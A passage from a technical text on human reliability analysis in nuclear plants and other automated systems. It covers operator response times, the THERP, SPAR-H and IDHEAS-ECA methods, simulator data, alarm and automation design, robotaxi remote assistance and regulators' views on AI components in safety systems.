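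The time available also depended on which action the captain chose. The chance of reaching a runway disappeared within seconds, while the river remained within reach for the rest of the glide. An analyst who checked only the return to LaGuardia would have concluded that the crew had no time to save the passengers.

### The probability of being late

Pilots who turned immediately still got different results, and control-room crews also differ in how long they take. To account for this variation, analysts calculate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

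Analysts often describe the time required with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This distribution suits response times because some responses take much longer than most. It also arises when difficulties multiply the time needed, as they may for drivers taking over from an automated car.

Suppose the median crew facing the leak needs 20 minutes for the whole response, and that the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4. About two-thirds of crews then take between 13 and 30 minutes, and one in twenty takes more than 39. With 45 minutes available, the probability of being late is

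P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(45/20) / 0.4) = 1 − Φ(2.03) ≈ 0.02

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. About 2% of crews would be late.

If stress and a flood of alarms lengthen the median to 30 minutes, the same calculation gives a probability of being late of 1 − Φ(1.01), or about 16%. This increase of half in the median time makes lateness more than seven times as likely, even though the typical crew still finishes with 15 minutes to spare.

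Other changes to the inputs matter as much. The figures in this table are also illustrative.

| Assumption about the crews | Assumption about the plant | Probability of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Median 20 minutes, log standard deviation 0.4 | 45 minutes available | 2% |
| Median 30 minutes, same spread | 45 minutes available | 16% |
| Median 20 minutes, log standard deviation 0.8 | 45 minutes available | 16% |
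| Median 20 minutes, log standard deviation 0.4 | Time available also varies: median 45, log standard deviation 0.2 | 3 to 4% |
| Nine in ten crews have a median of 20 minutes, the others 40, all with the original spread | 45 minutes available | 6% |

The third row gives the same result as the second, even though its typical crew is no slower than the first row's. So an analyst who knows the median well but has only guessed the spread does not know the probability of being late.

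The last row describes a plant where one crew in ten starts with the wrong explanation, perhaps that the cleaners' hose is to blame. Those crews make up about two-thirds of the late ones. An analyst who fitted a single curve to the typical crews would miss most of the risk. The plant's owner would probably gain more from a display that makes the falling tank level obvious than from training crews to close valves slightly faster.

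### Time and stress in THERP

Analysts rarely have a measured distribution for the action they are assessing, so they use methods with ready-made values. The oldest method still in common use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) presented it in a draft for comment, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final handbook followed in 1983.

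For diagnosis, the final handbook uses time-reliability curves, which give the probability that a crew still has not correctly diagnosed an event a given time after a clear signal. These are the main values of the nominal curve.

| Time since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
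| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The operator with the enlarged tank has 45 minutes in total and needs the last 8 for the action, which leaves 37 for diagnosis. On the curve, 37 minutes corresponds to a probability of failure somewhat below 1 in 1,000.

This is a very favourable estimate. Between 10 and 30 minutes, the curve is close to a lognormal distribution with a median of less than 5 minutes and a log standard deviation of about 0.6. An analyst who uses it assumes that about half of crews make the diagnosis within 5 minutes of the signal. That may be reasonable for a fault with unmistakable signs, but water in a drain pit is not a clear sign of a cracked pipe. Under the handbook, analysts can use an upper curve when crews have had little practice with an event, which raises the probability of failure at 30 minutes to 1 in 100.

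THERP accounts for stress mainly by multiplying the probability of errors in carrying out tasks. For experienced people, moderately high stress doubles the error probability in step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five in tasks where they have to monitor and control several things at once. This difference is consistent with experimental evidence that stress harms divided attention more than practised routines, but the exact factors, like the curves, are based much more on judgement than on measurement. Much of THERP's data came from outside the nuclear industry and dated largely from the 1960s.

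### Multipliers in SPAR-H

In SPAR-H, a simpler method developed for the NRC, analysts start with a basic error probability and multiply it by factors for the conditions. The reference page *SPAR-H* lists basic probabilities of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe eight factors, including available time, stress, complexity, training and procedures. Most of the eight have levels for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance.

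In the SPAR-H manual, high stress multiplies the probability of a failed diagnosis by 2 and extreme stress by 5. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, and extra time multiplies it by 0.1. If the time is inadequate, the analyst treats failure as certain.

In the leak example with high stress, an analyst who thinks the operator has extra time calculates 0.01 × 2 × 0.1, or 1 failure in 500. Another who thinks the time is barely adequate calculates 0.01 × 2 × 10, or 1 in 5. Their results differ by a factor of 100, although they disagree only about how long the diagnosis takes. SPAR-H therefore still requires analysts to estimate the time required, but they do so by choosing a category, where a reader of the analysis can easily overlook the estimate.

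Time pressure is also hard to count correctly, because SPAR-H treats it as part of stress rather than available time. An analyst could count the same shortage of time under both factors, or leave it out of each, assuming the other covers it. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers can be traced back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that either is right.

### Two ways to fail in IDHEAS-ECA

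The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) keeps lateness separate from other failures. Analysts estimate Pc, the probability that the crew fails for cognitive reasons even with enough time, and Pt, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both, so

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

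With an illustrative Pc of 1% and a Pt of 2%, the total is about 3%. If Pt rises to 16%, lateness accounts for nearly all of the total, so reducing Pc would hardly help.

To estimate Pc, analysts consider failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Twenty factors influence these failures, and one of them combines mental fatigue, time pressure and stress. For Pt, analysts enter distributions of the time available and the time required, as in the fourth row of the table of lateness probabilities. Stress can therefore raise Pc by making a crew more likely to make mistakes, and Pt by slowing the crew down.

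Analysts can derive a distribution from two percentiles, which they can estimate by asking experienced trainers how long a typical crew and a slow crew would take. If the trainers answer 20 minutes for the median and 39 for the slowest one in twenty, the log standard deviation is about 0.4 and 2% of crews miss the 45-minute limit. If they instead say 50 minutes for the slow crew, about 7% miss it. The result depends heavily on the slow-crew estimate, which is probably less reliable because few trainers have watched enough crews face the same fault to have seen the slowest one in twenty.

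Separating Pc from Pt is an improvement on SPAR-H because readers can see how much of the risk comes from lateness. In practice, the two can overlap. A crew that suspects the hose first makes a cognitive error, recovers, and is late as a result. If the analyst counts such crews under Pc only when they never recover, the distribution of time required has to include the time lost by those that do.

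### How long crews took at Oak Ridge

An NRC-funded programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tried to replace judgement with measured times. It began in the late 1970s to supply data for a draft of the response-time standard that the ANS later published. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reported on 24 teams of operators who faced up to ten malfunctions in a full-scope simulator. The operators came from three power companies and were attending their regular refresher training. A computer recorded every switch they moved.

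Response time ran from the first sign of trouble to the first significant correct action by anyone in the team. The draft standard allowed more time for rarer and more severe events.

| Malfunction | Median response | 95th percentile | Draft minimum before action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a fuel element | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Loss of outside power | 12 seconds | 55 seconds | 10 minutes |
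| Steam relief valve stuck open | 89 seconds | 350 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Leaking condenser tube | 75 seconds | 322 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Gradual loss of condenser vacuum | 185 seconds | 387 seconds | 5 minutes |

Operators responded fastest to the most severe event, the fuel damage. For the condenser leak and the loss of vacuum, the 95th percentile response time was longer than the draft's five minutes, which was meant to be cautious. Beare and colleagues explained the differences by what the operators could see and had to do. The fuel damage set off unmistakable alarms and an automatic shutdown, and all the operators knew the procedure for that. For the condenser leak, they had to check several instruments to find out which condenser was affected, and for the relief valve, someone had to walk to a recorder on a back panel.

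The results are good evidence against setting the time for diagnosis by severity alone. The leaking pipe has more in common with the condenser leak than with the fuel damage, although the two leaks differ in how much harm they could do. The results do not show that severity has no effect, because they include only one severe event and operators in a simulator do not fear a damaged reactor.

These times do not measure the time required, because they end at the first correct action. In one exercise, a faulty controller sent too much water to the reactor, and eight teams did not stop it before the reactor shut down automatically. At least one of these teams was recorded as responding correctly 23 seconds after the fault began, when it took the first step of the shutdown drill, even though it had failed to prevent the shutdown.

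The teams also had advantages over a normal crew. Most had four people, while two or three usually run a reactor, and the fastest member set the team's time. Beare and colleagues calculated that a group of four has about a 94% chance of including at least one person faster than average. Eight teams responded to the faulty controller before its alarm sounded, which the researchers attributed to the teams being alert because they expected something to happen at any minute.

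### Spread, slow teams and the tail

The Oak Ridge data support the lognormal shape, since the times did not differ significantly from it for any of the ten malfunctions. However, with at most 24 teams per malfunction, the test could have missed a considerable difference, particularly among the slowest teams. The 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two teams. If an analyst uses a fitted curve to claim that only one crew in 1,000 would be late, no observation directly supports that claim.

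The teams' response times varied more than the log standard deviation of 0.4 in the worked example implies. Their medians and 95th percentiles correspond to log standard deviations between about 0.45 and 1.3, with most above 0.6. The malfunction with the longest median had the smallest spread, so the relative spread may shrink as tasks get longer, perhaps because a crew that is slow at one step is often quick at the next. The Oak Ridge responses lasted seconds or a few minutes, so they cannot show whether 0.4 is realistic or too small for a 20-minute response.

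Few teams were consistently slow. The researchers ranked the teams on each malfunction and averaged the ranks. A team that was always the slowest would have averaged about 22, but the actual averages ranged from 7.75 to 15.5, and a team's rank on one malfunction was a poor predictor of its rank on the next. If regular crews behave the same way, an owner cannot remove the risk of lateness by finding and retraining the slow crews, because a different crew is slow each time. However, the teams were formed for the training week, and crews that work together for years may have more stable habits.

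### From simulator times to plant times

The Oak Ridge programme also compared its simulator times with real events. Researchers at Memphis State University used plant records to find how long operators had taken to perform the first correct manual action in similar faults. *Initial Simulator to Field Data Calibration* (Beare, Dorris and colleagues, 1983) presented the comparison as preliminary. According to the summary in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985), experienced operators at boiling water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field, and their times varied less. At pressurised water reactors, the other common type, simulator and field times were more comparable once the researchers used field data from the plant that the simulator copied.

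The sixfold difference may not apply to every response. It would be alarming if it did, since a 20-minute response in the simulator would take two hours in the plant. But if people in a real control room take a minute longer to notice that something is wrong, a 10-second response becomes seven times as long, while a 20-minute response becomes only 5% longer. The records cannot be used to tell which is the case, because operators usually logged times to the nearest minute, often some time after the event, which is far too coarse for actions that took seconds in the simulator. Krois and Haas called the findings suggestive but not conclusive.

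They also reported that teams omitted about 5% of the required actions, and that a team's errors had no apparent relationship to its speed. This supports separating Pc from Pt in IDHEAS-ECA, because a fast crew may still make errors.

The programme's last report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984), proposed a computer model that builds up a response from detection, thinking and operating the equipment, with an extra stage for recovering from errors. The model produces a probability distribution of the time to complete the action correctly, which analysts need and the simulator exercises had not measured. But it represents the plant as a simple delay before the plant exceeds its safety limits, so it leaves out the possibility that the operators' early actions change how much time they have.

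### Testing the predictions

Comparing a method's predictions with what crews then do is a harder test than fitting a curve to old data. The International HRA Empirical Study made this comparison from the late 2000s at the Halden research centre in Norway. Separate teams of analysts, using different methods, predicted how likely crews were to fail and what would cause them difficulty. Fourteen licensed crews then dealt with simulated accidents at a pressurised water reactor.

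One accident was a broken tube in a steam generator, which the crews had to identify and isolate within a set time. In the simple version, nearly all of them did so. In the other version, a steam line broke first and the usual radiation signals were missing, and about half the crews were late. Both versions required the same action, but in the second the crews had to infer the broken tube from water levels, much as the operator of the invented plant has to infer the crack from her tank.

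The analysts' predictions for the same action sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and analysts who used the same method did not always agree. No method was clearly the best. Fourteen crews are too few to check a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so the study could properly test only the predictions for the difficult actions, where several crews failed. For those actions, analysts helped most by recognising beforehand that missing signals would slow the diagnosis. A calculation that started from the typical time in the simple version would have been wrong, however carefully it was done.

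## Designs that give the operator time

If too many crews would act too late, a plant's owner can give them more time before harm occurs or help them finish sooner. Suppose the median crew facing the leaking pipe needs 30 minutes and has 45, so that about 16% of crews are late. A larger tank that allows 60 minutes would cut this to about 4%. A better display that cut the median to 22.5 minutes would have the same effect, because the probability of being late depends on the ratio of the time available to the median time needed.

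The tank is the safer choice because engineers can calculate how long it lasts for a leak of a given size. They would have to test the display on crews, and it might mainly help crews who would have responded quickly without it. However, the display would probably cost far less to add to an existing plant.

### Automatic protection and larger reserves

ONR considers automatic systems normally more reliable than operators at starting safety equipment, especially early in an event. In the invented plant, a computer could compare the flow of water into the circuit with the flow out, and close the isolating valves if the outflow stayed too far below the inflow for a minute. This would work whatever the operator was doing. It would need accurate flow sensors, a rule that distinguishes a leak from ordinary fluctuations, and power to move the valves.

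Automatic protection can fail to act, for example when a leak is too small for the sensors to detect. It can also act when nothing is wrong and shut off a healthy circuit. Designers reduce the risk of false action by installing several sensors and requiring a majority to agree. If each of three sensors had an independent 1 in 100 chance of a false reading, the chance of two or more false readings would be about 3 in 10,000. MCAS needed a high reading from only one sensor, so a single fault set it off. Majority voting doesn't help when one cause disables all the sensors, as ice did to the speed probes on flight 447.

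A larger reserve of water needs no fault detection to work, and it helps with leaks that nobody foresaw. But the time it provides depends on the fault. A tank that lasts 48 minutes with a given crack would last 24 if the crack leaked twice as fast.

A larger tank can also delay the alarm. Suppose the low-level alarm sounds when the tank is 80% full. If a full tank holds 25 minutes' worth of water, the alarm sounds after 5 minutes and leaves the operator 20. Doubling the tank's capacity delays the alarm to 10 minutes and leaves 40, so the extra 25 minutes' worth of water gives the operator only 20 more minutes. An alarm on the flow out of the tank would avoid this delay.

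### Passive cooling

A passive safety system works without outside power or commands. Fleming and colleagues define it as one that relies on the laws of nature, the properties of materials and energy stored in its own parts. For example, water can carry heat away from a reactor without a pump because it rises when hot and sinks again after giving off its heat. This may give operators hours or days to respond instead of minutes, as long as the water has a clear path and the heat has somewhere to go.

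Many passive systems still depend on a valve being in the right position. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a cooling system in which steam rose into pipes submerged in a tank of water, condensed and ran back to the reactor. It started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. It cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators switched it off and on to slow the cooling, and it was off when the tsunami struck. The flood cut the power to the valves and to the lights that showed whether they were open. For hours, managers in the site's emergency centre believed the system was working, while the reactor core overheated and melted.

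The operators had a legitimate reason to stop the system, since cooling a reactor vessel too fast can damage it. But a passive system that people can switch off needs a reliable way to switch it back on and a display that still works after a power failure.

### Stopping a car and flying an aircraft

An automated car can usually stop if nobody takes over. It needs working brakes, enough sensors to see where it is going and, ideally, somewhere to stop outside the traffic. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote to a US senator on behalf of the truck company Aurora that a driverless truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for remote help went unanswered. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report based on letters from seven companies, points out that such plans assume the vehicle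 can reach a safe place without the help it requested.

An aircraft has no equivalent state. The closest is steady flight, which can last only until the fuel runs out. Pilots who lose their speed readings can still hold a nose angle and engine thrust that they know will keep the aircraft near its normal speed. Doing this could have given the crew of flight 447 several minutes to diagnose the fault, but the crew of flight 1549 didn't have this option because they had almost no thrust.

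Some small aircraft carry an emergency system that chooses an airport and lands the plane if the pilot is incapacitated. The system needs a working engine, controls and sensors, so it protects passengers much better from the loss of the pilot than from a failing aircraft.

### Who may switch off a safety system

At Three Mile Island, operators turned down a safety system that the reactor needed. On the 737 MAX, pilots had to switch off an automatic system that was wrongly pushing the nose down. A design that stops operators from overriding automatic systems would prevent the error at Three Mile Island, but it may also stop a crew like the 737 MAX pilots from saving the aircraft.

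ONR's conditions for the first 30 minutes distinguish between these cases because they protect a system from operator interference only while it is responding correctly to a continuing demand. The operator may start a system early, as long as this does not impair the automatic response overall. If a system fails, she may restore it or bring the plant to a safe state in another way.

An owner may also want operators to act early for commercial reasons, perhaps to avoid a long shutdown. ONR then expects the owner to show that the operators' actions cannot counteract a safety system that is working correctly.

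The operator can use this authority well only if she knows whether the system has responded correctly. If a safety case relies on her to support a safety system in the first 30 minutes, ONR therefore expects the control room to show clearly whether the system has been called on, whether it has worked, and whether conditions have gone beyond what it can handle. At Fukushima, operators could not tell whether their safety systems were working after the control room lost power.

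A lock that keeps emergency pumps running while the protection signal lasts would probably have prevented the mistake at Three Mile Island, because the pressure in the cooling circuit was still low. The same kind of lock on the 737 MAX would have been disastrous, because the false sensor signal persisted and the crew that landed safely would have been unable to use the cutout switches. How much authority designers can safely take from operators therefore depends on how reliable the signal is. There is a good case for a lock if the signal comes from several independent sensors, but almost none if it comes from only one.

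A driving experiment suggests why designers are tempted to give the machine the final say. O'Hara and Higgins report that Itoh and Inagaki (2014) tested three ways of stopping drivers from steering into a passing vehicle: alerting the driver, stiffening the steering wheel, and overriding the driver to steer to a safe position. The override was the most effective, and the other two gave similar results. The drivers found all three acceptable but liked the override least. The experiment supports an override when the car detects the hazard correctly and there is no time to deliberate. It gives much weaker support for overriding an operator who has half an hour and may know something that the sensors haven't detected.

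### Early warning and false alarms

An earlier alarm can also give the operator more time. ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), a guide to displays and controls, calls for a conspicuous early warning of any change that affects safety. In the invented plant, an alarm for missing water might sound 5 minutes before the one in the drain pit.

To sound that early, the alarm has to react to small changes, some of which are harmless. Suppose a real leak occurs once in 10 years and the early alarm sounds falsely once a month. The operator then hears about 120 false alarms for every real one. Nearly every alarm the operator hears is false, even though the system is correct almost all the time because it is usually silent when there is no leak.

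In an experiment published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who did the same would ignore almost every early warning, including the real one. If engineers made the alarm less sensitive, so that it sounded falsely only once every two years, she would hear five false alarms for each real one. She might get only 2 of the 5 extra minutes, but she would be far more likely to use them.

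Staged alerts are a compromise in which a discreet notice appears when a little water is missing, and a loud alarm follows if the loss continues or nobody responds. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) tested something similar with experienced drivers in a simulator. One system gave an alert when the car drifted from its lane, then a warning if the driver did not steer back. Another continuously displayed the car's position. Drivers with the staged system spent more time in the centre of the lane and wandered less. O'Hara and Higgins note that the experiment compared alerts with a display, so it cannot show that the second stage helped.

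Once an emergency has begun, the operator may need fewer alarms. NuScale, a US developer of small reactors, designed an alarm system that changes mode when a reactor shuts down automatically and silences alarms so that operators can concentrate on the more important ones. Suppose a similar system held back 71 of the 81 new alarms in the invented alarm flood: the 6 from the shutdown, the 35 from equipment that stops afterwards and the 30 that keep returning. With only 10 new alarms left, the operator could find the earlier one from the drain pit much more easily.

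Hiding the alarms expected after a shutdown is risky because they can also have another cause. Low flow is normal when the pumps have stopped, but a blocked pipe would also produce it. The operator should therefore be able to call up the hidden alarms, and engineers should not hide any that could be the only sign of a second fault.

### Displays that show trends and automation

A number on a screen showing how full a tank is gives the operator perception, the first level of situation awareness. To see that the tank is emptying, she has to remember an earlier reading or wait for the next one. Drivers in Lu's experiment similarly had to watch other cars for some time before they could judge how fast those cars were going. A graph of the tank readings over the past half-hour removes the wait, and an estimate of when the tank will run dry gives her the projection as well.

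Such an estimate assumes that the leak stays the same. It could falsely reassure her if the crack is widening, so the display should also show how fast the flow is changing.

The operator also needs to see what the automation is doing. O'Hara and Higgins cite many studies in which displays gave too little information about the automation's goals, current activities and performance. They also cite evidence that people detect automation failures better when a display makes the automation's behaviour easy to see, particularly if the display combines related readings. NuScale's design has icons for some automated sequences, and a red box appears around an icon if its sequence fails.

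For the leaking pipe, a useful display would show how much the controller is adding to keep the level normal, for example "adding 40 litres a minute, usually 2". A red box would not have helped, because the controller never failed. Designers can show any controller's current and usual output without predicting which fault will raise it.

Extra displays take time to use. ONR distinguishes the operator's main task from the secondary work of finding and combining information, such as moving between screens. If the graph of the tank level is four screens away, the operator will probably look at it only after she begins to suspect a problem with the tank.

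### Automation that keeps the operator involved

A plant that protects itself for half an hour gives its operators less to do, and they may go years without a serious intervention. When an emergency begins, they have more time but are further out of the loop. In a simulated reactor shutdown, Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) found that graduate students performed better and had a lower workload when more of the task was fully automatic, but had poorer situation awareness.

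One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does while it is running. The operator can command a change, or the system can make one when performance drops, the number of tasks rises, or physical signs such as changes in brain activity indicate high workload. The machine can take over tasks when the operator is busy and return them when she is not.

The most relevant test is a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. People without professional flying experience tracked a target and managed fuel in a flight simulator while a computer monitored the engines. Some of them periodically had to do the engine task manually, and afterwards they were about 66% better at detecting failures of the automation. If this is a relative gain, it would raise a detection rate of 30% to about 50%, which still leaves half the failures undetected.

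O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage its failures. In this one, the manual periods followed a timetable, although for one group the computer took the task back only if the person did it badly. The benefit may therefore come from occasionally doing the task by hand, which needs no sensors or complex triggers. The operator of the invented plant could fill the circuit manually for ten minutes every few hours. She would notice a leak quickly while doing so, and for some time afterwards she would know how much water the circuit normally takes.

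The evidence that adaptive automation improves ordinary performance is broader but often flawed. Wilson and Russell (2007) reported a 50% improvement when operators of simulated drones got help at times of high workload. They compared this only with no help, so help given at any time might have worked as well. Sebok and colleagues (2003) ran a better test. One group of students got help with a tracking task when their brain activity indicated a high workload. Another group got the same help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, so the timing mattered.

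Changing the level of automation can also make the operator's job harder. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching between levels harmed performance when people already had a lot to do. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found that people performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves, but their workload increased. The best time to give an operator practice is therefore a quiet shift, and the worst is the first few minutes of an emergency. A system that reacts to every brief change in the operator's pulse could also repeatedly hand over the same task and take it back.

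Another way to keep operators involved is to make the machine wait for their approval. NuScale's startup runs in automatic sequences, and an operator checks each one before starting the next. But operators may give approval without checking. In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008), students managed faults in a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. They followed its wrong suggestions about half the time, and did so about as often when they carried out the actions themselves as when they only approved them.

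### One assistant for many robotaxis

Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the United States, employs remote assistants who do not watch the traffic continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a request, and an assistant gives advice that the car can reject. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, although not every car is on the road at once.

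In a letter released with Interiano's, Waymo wrote that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds" and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. The car keeps driving in the meantime, so an assistant who is slow to understand the scene should not cause a collision. These are the company's own statements. According to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

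Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can serve with a simple formula:

machines per person = (time between requests ÷ time per request) + 1

If a car runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one assistant can serve 41 cars. If she needs another 20 seconds to orient herself in each new street, the number falls to 25. If a widespread problem then makes every car send a request after only 2 minutes, it falls to 3. The formula assumes that requests arrive one after another, but several may arrive together, so a company needs more people than the formula gives.

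On 20 December 2025, a power failure put traffic lights out across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

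A single car that stops and waits as a fallback is usually a minor nuisance, but dozens doing so at once are a hazard, especially for emergency vehicles. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. This would be hard for an assistant who sees each car as a separate request. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

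Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they need to request fewer human checks, which it had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment. This probably reduces the backlog more than hiring a few extra assistants would, because demand can rise many times over within minutes. It also removes some checks when the streets are unusual, which is an improvement only if the cars assess dark junctions well.

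Markey's office was more concerned about transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. A tenth of a second matters little when someone needs several seconds to understand a scene, but more when they are steering remotely, which Tesla allows as a last resort at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

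Quick advice can also be wrong. The same report cites an NTSB investigation of a case in which an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it, so its own sensors evidently did not act as an independent check.

### Reactors supervised from a distance

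Under plans for small reactors, an operator would oversee fewer machines than in a taxi fleet but have more to understand. Morrow and Hughes Green describe proposals for control centres that would run several reactors, on one site or many, sometimes with operators entirely off-site. In *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues expect companies to propose remote operation for its economies of scale. The rules are still developing, and the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists alternatives to the current minimum staffing among the questions the agency expects to face.

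A robotaxi assistant can often answer from a few camera images, but a reactor operator who turns from one unit to another needs to know what the second unit has been doing for the past hour. The operator may also act on the wrong unit, which Morrow and Hughes Green count among the errors that digital control rooms make possible. NuScale's design is meant to prevent this error by automatically selecting the unit to which an alarm belongs.

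As in San Francisco, the hardest case is when one cause creates several emergencies at once. Suppose the operator supervises six plants like the invented one, and an earthquake cracks pipes in three of them. Each leak takes her 20 minutes to deal with, and she has 45 minutes before it is too late. If she handles them one at a time, she finishes after 20, 40 and 60 minutes, so she misses the deadline for the third. A staffing study that tested one leak at a time would have found a 25-minute margin at all six plants.

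An event that affects several plants at once, such as an earthquake, may also cut the link to the control centre. The NRC's 2026 licensing rule for advanced reactors distinguishes plants that need operators to help deal with an accident from plants that can deal with one entirely on their own. A plant that can cool itself for days gives the operator time to work through three sites in turn, or to send someone if the connection fails. If a plant needs her within 45 minutes, its owner would have to show that she can still reach its controls after the earthquake and that no other plant will need her at the same time.

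## What AI components change

The controller in the invented plant follows a rule an engineer wrote: if the level in the circuit falls, add water. An AI component, such as a neural network, gets most of its behaviour from the data its developers trained it on, and nobody writes down what it should do for every input. It can fail and leave an operator to deal with the consequences, but it can also help her diagnose other failures. The discussion of AI failures rests mainly on engineering argument, because the nuclear industry has little experience of AI in safety systems, but there are some experiments on AI advice.

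### Uses that nobody can check in time

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which sets out principles rather than requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement.

| | AI informs or advises people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
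|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could have a significant effect | Region 3, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

In region 3, people can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. An engineer can spend a week checking a proposed maintenance schedule for the isolating valves, though an error she misses could still do great harm. In region 4, a person may be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. The regulators conclude that in this region either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must limit the damage when it doesn't.

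They do not define a reasonable time for checking an AI's recommendation. In an emergency, the obvious test is whether the check fits within the operator's time margin. If the check takes 6 minutes, an operator with a 7-minute margin has time to do it, but one with a 2-minute margin does not. The same AI tool could therefore be checkable in a plant with a large storage tank but not in one with a small tank.

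Nobody can verify conventional software's decisions as it makes them either, but engineers can check the program against its specification before they install it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a British safety consultancy's report for ONR, explains why this is much harder for AI. If engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program to produce it. Testing does not make up for the missing specification, because an AI model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs. An AI system in region 4 therefore has no dependable check before or during use.

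A failure that looks harmless can also affect safety. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that decides which turbine maintenance a plant can skip. If it cuts too much, the turbine stops unexpectedly more often, causing more reactor shutdowns and more demands on the reactor's safety systems. An operator dealing with one of those shutdowns would have little reason to suspect the maintenance program.

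### Faults without a known signature

CNSC, ONR and the NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits in their plant and readily see when one is not working as expected. Suppose the plant's controller should open a valve when the circuit level falls below 60%, but the level is 55% and the valve is shut. The operator knows at once that something is wrong and can start by checking whether the signal reached the controller and whether the valve is stuck.

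Now suppose a neural network sets the valve from 200 readings. If the valve is still shut at 55%, there might be a fault, or the delay might turn out to be justified. Adelard notes that a highly autonomous AI may begin a good plan with steps so unconventional that people mistake them for a failure and intervene. The operator can therefore lose time by wrongly suspecting a fault, as well as by trusting a faulty AI.

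Operators also have less chance to learn to recognise AI faults from experience. A wrong output may look plausible, with no visible symptom of a fault. Retraining a model to correct one error can also change its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so what an operator learned about an earlier version may no longer be true.

Unexpected behaviour is also more likely when the inputs differ from the training data, for example because another component has failed. An AI controller trained on years of normal operation may have had no examples of cracked pipes in its training data. If a pipe cracked, the controller could fail too, and the operator would have to work out which readings reflect the leak and which reflect the controller's response to it. A confidence figure on the screen would be of limited help, because Adelard warns against treating such figures as probabilities.

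Andreas Bye of the Halden research project doubts that AI creates new kinds of failure for human reliability analysts to consider. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) argues that the person's role towards the technology is what matters, and that methods which start from the person still apply. Adelard sees more difficulty, because these methods need an accurate description of the system and clear criteria for success. Bye is probably right that the methods still apply, but Adelard's concern probably holds for the numbers that go into them, since trainers who have never seen a crew face a particular AI fault have little basis for estimating how long a slow crew would take.

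However, the operator does not always need to know why an AI component failed. If an independent gauge shows that the tank is emptying, she can isolate the leak without knowing why the AI kept the valve shut. An opaque AI delays her most when it is also her main source of information, or when no simple action brings the plant to a safe state.

### Why a person usually takes over

When a monitor detects that an AI is failing, the system needs a fallback. Conventional software is rarely an option, according to Adelard, because engineers would normally have used it instead of AI if it could do the job. A second AI is also a doubtful backup, since it may fail in the same way if it learned from the same data, and a different AI would be another opaque system for developers to test. The remaining options are to bring the plant to a safe state, hand over to a person, or do both.

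Bye describes a case from the chemical industry in which a conventional controller could not be used to regulate the level in a tank, but a machine-learning controller worked perfectly once trained. If that controller had failed, no conventional one could have replaced it. But where an AI component only improves on an existing conventional system, for example by saving energy, the owner can keep the old system as a backup.

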